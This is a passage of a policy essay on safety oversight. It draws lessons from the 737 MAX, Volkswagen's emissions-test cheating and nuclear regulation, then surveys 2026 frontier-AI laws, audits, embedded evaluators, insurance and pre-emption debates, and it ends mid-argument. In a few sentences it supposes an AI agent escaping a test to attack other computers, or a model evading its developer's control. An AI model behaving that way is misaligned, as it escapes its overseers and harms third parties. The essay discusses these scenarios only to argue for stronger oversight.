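After the second crash, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification of the 737 MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had delegated a high share of the work to Boeing while knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for testing it. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key parts of the aircraft. The report did not object to delegation itself, which most countries use.

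Safety standards could have forced a closer review even if nobody at Boeing spoke up, but the rules for modifying an approved aircraft require the manufacturer to reassess only the changed parts and the parts they affect. MCAS was new, but it did not alter the existing sensor, so the sensor fell outside the review. The rules did not cover an old part that could affect a new one, as the sensor affected MCAS in both crashes.

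The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still misunderstood MCAS. Even with stricter compliance checks, the FAA would probably have approved the same aircraft.

### Four seconds to respond

All these safeguards relied on Boeing's assumption that airline pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. Boeing took that figure from flight testing. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a fault to imitate the delay of an ordinary crew, usually one second to notice the problem and three to react.

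MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds it would move by

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot could easily overcome. On the two flights that crashed, the first push lasted nine or ten seconds and moved the surface more than twice as far. After a pilot corrected it, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure dated back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. Test pilots also know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. NASA researchers had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

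Boeing's main simulator tests could not expose the error. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, explains that Boeing moved the tail surface in the simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the same sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing never tested how pilots would cope with all of this at once. It rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and the rating determined how much protection the design needed.

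Boeing rated another MCAS failure "hazardous", with a target probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a fault by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of flight conditions, so a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 was enough to meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not the industry's usual method.

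European and Canadian authorities had also reviewed the aircraft's development process. They had their own staff and legal powers, but regulators align their rules so that manufacturers don't have to meet a different standard in each country. The shared assumption about pilots was a source of common-cause failure, and the NTSB warned that aircraft approved abroad could have the same weakness because of the aligned rules.

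### Between the crashes

Ordinary pilots found the right response before the first crash. On the evening before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, MCAS pushed the nose of the same plane down on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches they had used, and the next crew never learned what they had done.

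A warning light might also have helped. Boeing had promised that every MAX would have an alert showing when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, and a delegated reviewer agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. Boeing did not tell the airlines, although the software supplier believed it had.

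After the Lion Air crash, missing information was no longer the main obstacle. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if MCAS was not fixed, the worldwide fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on new software because it believed it lacked the data to justify grounding them. Its head of aviation safety later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

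An FAA office drafted a review of MCAS in February 2019 and found no violation of the rules. Meanwhile, Boeing asked the FAA to require only that pilots read about the system. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the agency replied that it would consider this but doubted that reading would be enough.

### Who grounded the aircraft, and who paid

By 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said it still saw no basis for doing so. It grounded the plane the next day, after Boeing presented wreckage evidence and flight paths that linked the two crashes.

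The foreign authorities required less proof than the FAA to stop flights, though they knew no more than it did. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months, and these authorities considered that enough reason to stop flights until somebody could explain the crashes. Separate powers were valuable here because each country could close its own airspace without American permission. The benefit was limited, since none of these authorities had grounded the aircraft after the first crash.

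| Route | What it did | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign authorities | Grounded the MAX before the FAA did | Waited for a second crash |
| FAA | Kept it grounded until November 2020, then required new software and simulator training | Left weak checks on Boeing's factories |
| Congress | Published internal records and changed certification law in December 2020 | Acted after the deaths |
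| Prosecutors | Reached a $2.5 billion settlement in January 2021 | Convicted no one for the crashes |
| Civil courts | Brought compensation to families and a $237.5 million settlement of a shareholder suit | Could not require a safer design |
| Employees | Gave investigators documents and testimony | Could not stop production themselves |

The new software compares both sensors and can push the nose down only once for each event. Congress also made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency a say in who becomes a delegated reviewer. These changes addressed faults the inquiries had exposed.

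The FAA's retesting of the 737 MAX was not wholly independent. The Senate Commerce Committee, which began its inquiry with information from whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. It also found that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

Liability came slowly and fell mostly on the company. Of the $2.5 billion settlement, about $244 million was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines that had bought the aircraft. Prosecutors charged only one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. A Delaware judge let the shareholder suit proceed in 2021, partly because Boeing's board had had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The suit exposed a gap that the FAA had not been looking for, because the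 agency's job was to check the aircraft.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed four bolts to make a repair, that nobody had put them back, and that Boeing had no record of the work.

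The correction had been narrow. Five years of inquiries had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, and the missing bolts were a problem in Boeing's manufacturing. The failure had nothing to do with MCAS, so it isn't evidence that the earlier repair was faulty.

In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Renton factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that production pressure was harming quality. Pierson told Congress in December 2019 that when they met, he said the military would halt production over such problems, and the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Legislators and the public now knew of his concerns, but no authority made Boeing fix the factory before the panel blew out.

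The accident happened two days before Boeing's settlement with prosecutors was due to expire. In May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then reached a new settlement and asked the judge to drop the charge, which he did in November 2025. The FAA acted faster. It grounded the affected aircraft within a day, limited production to 38 a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. Because Boeing could not put off the production limit through years of litigation, the limit gave its managers an immediate reason to improve quality.

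### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

The FAA approved the MAX on incomplete information. Volkswagen falsified the test on which its regulators relied.

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in September 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test by tracking the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The cars used their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they turned them down and gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

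The discovery came from testing cars on the road. More laboratory tests would have passed the same cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a small research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars sold under strict American rules were clean on the road. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California in 2013. They also drove one of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back.

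| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the legal limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Mostly within the limit, except on some hilly roads |

The two Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory, which made it hard to blame their road results on a general weakness of diesel engines or a fault in the equipment.

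The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. They could not force Volkswagen to explain itself, but California's regulator and the EPA could, although it took them 16 months. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would solve the problem. California tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted far too much on the road. The two regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave a proper explanation.

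When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it accepted that an employee had told California officials about the software in August 2015, against instructions from superiors. The company formally admitted to the software on 3 September 2015. It later agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to repair or buy back cars.

Each route supplied something the others lacked. The research group had a new question, the university had the equipment, and the regulators could keep next year's cars off the market. The penalties came only after Volkswagen had confessed, so it was the need for advance approval that ended the deadlock. The discovery was also partly luck, since the researchers had not set out to find fraud and the cars had been on sale for about five years before anyone took these measurements.

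### Why Europe had not acted

European officials had much of the same evidence earlier. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre published measurements showing that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Since 2007, European law had banned software that switches off pollution controls, with some exceptions. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that neither the Commission nor national governments had properly looked for such software.

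Part of the reason was that almost every manufacturer's diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Because the problem was so widespread, officials attributed it to an unrealistic laboratory test. The test was unrealistic, and they spent years designing a better one, but this explanation hid the cheating by some companies.

The division of powers also discouraged enforcement. A carmaker could choose which national authority would approve a model, and one approval allowed sales throughout the European market. The carmaker also paid the laboratory that ran the tests. Twenty-eight national governments could have investigated, but only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it, and a strict authority could lose business to a lenient one. Sah and Stiglitz's model of organisations predicts this weakness when any one of several bodies can give approval.

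American regulators may have found it easier to be strict because they had less at stake. Diesels made up about half of new cars in Europe but only a few per cent in the United States, and Volkswagen was a foreign company with a small American market share. The same officials might have been slower to act against a large domestic industry. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, so it can act when a national authority does not.

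### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry has a longer record of several overseers working side by side. Much of the current arrangement dates from the accident at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979.

A valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also wrongly concluded from another instrument that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the commission President Carter appointed to investigate expected mental distress to be the main health effect.

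The commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse. But it did not put most of the blame on the operators. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to send every plant clear instructions, but it had sent none by the time the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island thirteen months later.

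The commission found that the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. Years without a serious accident had persuaded officials and companies that the plants were safe enough. The commission called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation and attitudes, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

### Inspectors, peers and insurers

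The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within two months of the report. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years, and announces its ratings of the plants at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that companies accept this because the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant, so each has a reason to put pressure on the worst performers.

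Insurance adds to that pressure. The companies own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. For harm to the public, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry has to pay. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With 94 reactors, the total is roughly

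$0.5 billion + 94 × $0.166 billion = $16 billion

Congress would have to decide who pays for any harm above the liability limit. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, so the limit could leave victims and taxpayers with most of the cost of a very large accident. In Shavell's model, a limit like this makes companies take too little care. The shared contribution partly offsets this by giving each owner a financial interest in its neighbours' safety, but it can't make up for the harm above the limit.

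Plants have run much more reliably since. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. These figures can't show how much INPO contributed, because the NRC's rules, operators' training and the electricity market all changed over the same period. Every American plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group.

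No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After n years of reactor operation without a meltdown, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per reactor is below about 3/n. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since the accident, which puts that limit at about 1 in 1,500. With almost 100 reactors, a risk just below the limit would still mean a meltdown about every 16 years on average.

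INPO's experience at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure depends on a public regulator. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's directors how badly their executives had responded to its criticism, and the company's leaders left.

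The arrangement would be hard to copy among companies that compete directly. In 1979 most American power companies had regional monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, so inspectors borrowed from one developer would learn another's commercial secrets.

Critics object that all these nuclear overseers depend on the same industry. Its companies fund INPO, own the mutual insurer and pay most of the NRC's budget through fees. The companies all want to avoid a meltdown, which could end nuclear power in the United States, but they also want to keep plants running and problems private. INPO does not publish its ratings.

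The 2002 case at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant tested this objection. The NRC's staff suspected cracks in the equipment on top of the reactor and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Years of NRC inspections and INPO reviews had missed the corrosion. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

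## The laws and agreements that create oversight of frontier AI

The NRC had the power to shut down Davis-Besse in 2001 but hesitated to use it. No American law written for AI gives any official a similar power over a frontier model. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require developers to describe their own safety work, and developers also let in outside evaluators under voluntary agreements.

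| Arrangement | What others learn, and from whom | Who can compel what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, reports | Safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports, written by the developer | The state attorney general can seek fines | January 2026 |
| California's SB 53, whistleblowers | What a safety employee decides to report | Courts can remedy retaliation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, reports | Documents, risk assessments and incident reports, written by the developer | The European Commission can fine the developer or restrict a model | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
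| EU AI Act, inspection | What the Commission finds when it examines a model itself | The same | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, whistleblowers | What an insider decides to report | Courts can remedy retaliation | Channel November 2025, protection August 2026 |
| Federal testing before release | Results for models the developer chooses to submit | Nothing under the scheme itself | Order of June 2026 |
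| White House accord | What an auditor hired by the developer tells its board | Nothing | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| Embedded assessors | What evaluators see inside the company | Nothing, but they can publish | October and November 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, written by the developer | The state attorney general can seek fines | January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Findings of auditors whom the developer may hire | The state can strike off an auditor | Rules due in 2027 |
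| Lawsuits | Internal documents that a court orders the developer to produce | Courts can award damages and sometimes order a company to stop | Already available |

### Reports that developers write themselves

SB 53 has become the template for American laws on frontier AI. It covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model helps kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties. A developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, post a report before offering a new frontier model to others, send its assessments of catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, and tell that office about critical safety incidents.

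Developers have 15 days to report most incidents, but most kinds of incident count only if somebody has died or been injured, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. A developer may therefore not have to report an AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company's computers, even though reports of such near misses would help a regulator prevent something worse.

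SB 53 forbids developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials must discover that a statement is false before they can punish it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Those audits would have helped officials find false statements, but the enacted law does not require them.

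The law protects some of the people who could contradict a false report. An employee who works on catastrophic risks can warn the attorney general or a federal authority, and the developer is not allowed to retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. The law doesn't protect contractors or former employees, who may know as much and risk less by speaking up.

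New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from January 2027, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois has passed a similar law. Three states will then receive reports on the same models, all based on the developer's same internal tests. If those tests missed a danger, all three states will probably miss it too.

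### What Europe adds

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to document their general-purpose models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk.

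These duties are broad, and the Act leaves the detail to European technical standards. Until standards for these models exist, a developer can show compliance by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. The code asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models. A developer can skip this if it shows that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

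Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and require access to models so that it can examine them, directly or through independent experts. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Like the NRC, the Commission combines detection and compulsion. The main gap is that the duties apply to models on the European market, so a model that an American developer uses only internally may fall outside them.

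Insiders can report to the EU's AI Office through a secure channel that opened in November 2025, and European law has protected them from retaliation since August 2026. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report a serious danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The bill went to a House committee in May 2025, but the committee had not begun to amend or vote on it by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

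### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California became the first state to regulate who may audit AI systems when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, according to Mondaq. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. SB 813 creates a higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors who satisfy the state that they can assess AI risks. Newsom then moved up the dates to May 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 2027 for the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

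The law states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Its incentive is that if someone sues over harm done by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much weaker than the legal protection Dean Ball proposed, so it should displace less liability. It may also discourage developers that expect criticism from ordering an audit, because a critical audit could help the person suing.

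The final version of AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit, according to the legislative summaries on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. Dropping the extension removed a useful protection against companies rewarding auditors with jobs later.

SB 813 also directs the state to accept, where practical, audits that a company has already commissioned to meet similar requirements. This saves developers money and time. But if California, an insurer and the company's board all accept the same audit, they are relying on a single check.

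The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal framework, argues that third-party audits, like several other parts of those proposals, rely on methods that nobody has yet developed. A register can exclude an auditor with a conflict of interest, but an honest auditor would still lack a reliable test for whether a model will evade its developer's control.

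### A pledge with dates attached

The federal government has relied mainly on developers' promises. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked them to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House decided to keep the testing framework secret from everyone except the participating companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether any model has failed.

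On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
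- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three

These four layers fall short of defence in depth because the company supplies three of them and hires the fourth. A single chief executive could strengthen or weaken all four, depending on how cautious they are. The board committee, which Boeing lacked for aircraft safety, is the best protection against this dependence on one person. But nobody outside the company can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

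CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists dates the signatories agreed to at a meeting on 3 December. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards it would presumably check against, which the companies will write themselves.

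Senator Adam Schiff thinks competitive pressure will keep any pledge of this kind from lasting, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A public pledge by all six at once eases that pressure a little, because each knows the others have promised the same. It would ease the pressure more if each could also see whether the others were keeping the promise.

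### Evaluators inside the companies

Assessors embedded in a company get much more information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access very similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

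OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
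| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each organisation |
| What the company can remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| What the company can delay | It has no veto over reports | It can request a delay |

Embedded assessors have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and they report to an authority that can restrict its business. An embedded assessor learns a great deal but has to rely on publicity, and the company decides whether to invite the assessor back. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

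The right to redact matters for the same reason. Some redactions hide passwords or instructions for making weapons, and no sensible evaluator would object to those. But readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified if they can't see what was removed. If the assessor could give the full report to a regulator and the redacted one to the public, the company could keep its secrets from the public without controlling what the regulator sees.

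METR also works inside both companies, so it may notice a weakness at one because it has seen the other do better. But a blind spot in METR's methods would affect its work at both. OpenAI's use of four organisations with different specialities gives some protection against this, provided their scopes overlap enough for one to catch what another misses.

### Who should choose the referee

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for regulatory markets is the best-developed case for giving private verifiers a central role. Under it, licensed private regulators compete to sell companies oversight that meets the government's goals, such as keeping risk below a set maximum. These regulators have an incentive, mostly absent in a government department, to find cheaper and better methods, and they can pay the salaries that AI specialists command. The government monitors the results and withdraws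 the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The scheme works only if the government can measure the results. Otherwise, competition rewards the regulator that is easiest to please. Gabriel Weil points to this failure in his comparison with credit-rating agencies. In Gujarat, pollution auditors became more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them.

To address the problem, SB 813 lets a developer pay an IVO but bars payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO can still hope for repeat business. Suppose an IVO earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. The harsh report would reduce the IVO's expected income next year by $800,000, even though this year's fee is the same whatever it finds.

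Licensing helps by giving the IVO a reason not to soften its reports, since it could lose its licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls licensing the bare minimum. Without it, he expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In the example above, an IVO with $10 million of yearly income would refuse to soften a report if doing so carried more than an 8% chance of losing its licence for a year. The state therefore has to catch softened reports fairly often, which it can't do without its own experts and information.

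Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that California published in November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The report recommends that the state require independent verification for large developers and license the verifiers. It also suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to the verifiers, CalMatters reports. This would limit market competition to protect the verifiers' independence. They could still compete to win a licence and to develop better tests, but would have less reason to please the companies they examine.

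### Can insurers price the risk?

Weil would rely on compulsory insurance instead. No American law requires AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm, so the proposal would need a new statute, as well as a liability rule strict enough to put insurers at real risk of paying claims. California has moved slightly towards such a rule. Since January 2026, developers there have been unable to defend themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may help show how far existing law reaches.

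There are no past AI catastrophes from which insurers could work out a price. Suppose six developers have each run frontier models for four years without one. The rule used above for nuclear reactors puts the upper limit on the yearly risk at about 3 ÷ 24, or one in eight per developer. For a $10 billion policy, the fair premium could therefore be anything from almost nothing to

$10 billion × 0.125 = $1.25 billion a year

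The records hardly help insurers narrow the price, and models change so quickly that experience from four years ago may not apply. The risk is also difficult to spread, because thousands of businesses may use the same AI model and one fault could make them all claim on the same day. House fires in different cities, by contrast, are mostly unrelated.

These are strong reasons to doubt that insurers can price the risk accurately, but they cover other rare events, such as nuclear accidents, by inspecting the client and modelling what could go wrong. A premium that is too high or too low overall can still make companies safer if the discount for taking a precaution is larger than the cost of the precaution.

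To set the discount, the insurer has to know what the developer is doing. The insurer may refuse to pay if the developer hid a danger when applying, which gives developers a reason to be truthful. But in a catastrophe, that refusal would hurt the victims, who would be left with a claim against a company that couldn't pay. Compulsory schemes can prevent this by making the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from its client. Under such a scheme, the insurer needs to inspect the developer thoroughly before it signs, and it would probably hire the same few evaluators as everyone else.

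### One federal authority, or the states as well

The sharpest dispute in late 2026 is over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state ones. The Great American AI Act, drafted in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It would have put frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised against passing it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

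By December, Congress had three main proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The table compares these proposals with Anthropic's draft bill and California's recommendations, and none of the five is law.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | What happens to state laws |
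|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | IVOs | Commerce Department | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | IVOs | Commerce Department, which has to approve each release | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Stronger ones remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports give way |
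| California's recommendations | IVOs licensed by the state | State officials, with court review afterwards | They would become state law |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three congressional proposals and the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest weakness is that most of its provisions would take 18 months to begin, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

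Politico published details of Anthropic's draft bill in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises the conditions for halting a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. It would also have to threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or severe injury of more than 50 people. Commerce officials would have to convince a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model by itself. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds that officials would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. It also interprets the draft as preserving the government's powers under other laws.

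Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said pre-emption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard, as in nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. Anthropic also promised to revise the text to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut its models down. Technology groups add that different rules in different states are expensive to follow.

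The limits on stop orders also reflect a reasonable fear that a president who can halt any model immediately could use that power against a company for political reasons. Bullock accepts this risk as a possible justification for weaker emergency powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and lifted the controls at the end of the month. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, according to Lau and colleagues. The administration had already banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

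Critics reply that the draft protects developers better than the public. Nathan Calvin, whose comments thezvi also collects, objects that it would take away state courts' power to stop a dangerous model and set an absurdly high bar for the federal government. Judges would have to weigh the harm an order does to the developer, but would not be told to weigh the harm of doing nothing. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argues that the bill would leave AI to one agency in an administration that favours self-regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted by Exame, wants the government to set binding standards instead of letting developers write and relax their own.

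A law can guard against abuse without making officials wait for a judge, as California's recommendations show. State officials could halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the mildest measure that removes the danger, and lift it once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but the model would stay off while the court decides. Under Anthropic's draft, it would keep running. A mistaken shutdown of a few days would lose a chatbot's developer customers and money, but a few days' delay in stopping a model that is attacking other computers could do far more harm, so California's approach seems better for true emergencies.

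Cimino's comparison with nuclear safety is apt, but it doesn't clearly favour pre-emption. American states can't regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, though people harmed by a plant can sue under state law. So when the NRC hesitated over Davis-Besse, Ohio had no authority to close the plant on radiation safety grounds. Foreign authorities, by contrast, could ground the 737 MAX while the FAA still saw no reason to.

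Some invented figures show what a second authority might add. Suppose that, when a model is dangerous, the evaluator reports it 80% of the time, Commerce officials act on 80% of reports, and the judge agrees in 80% of those cases. The model is stopped only if all three do their part:

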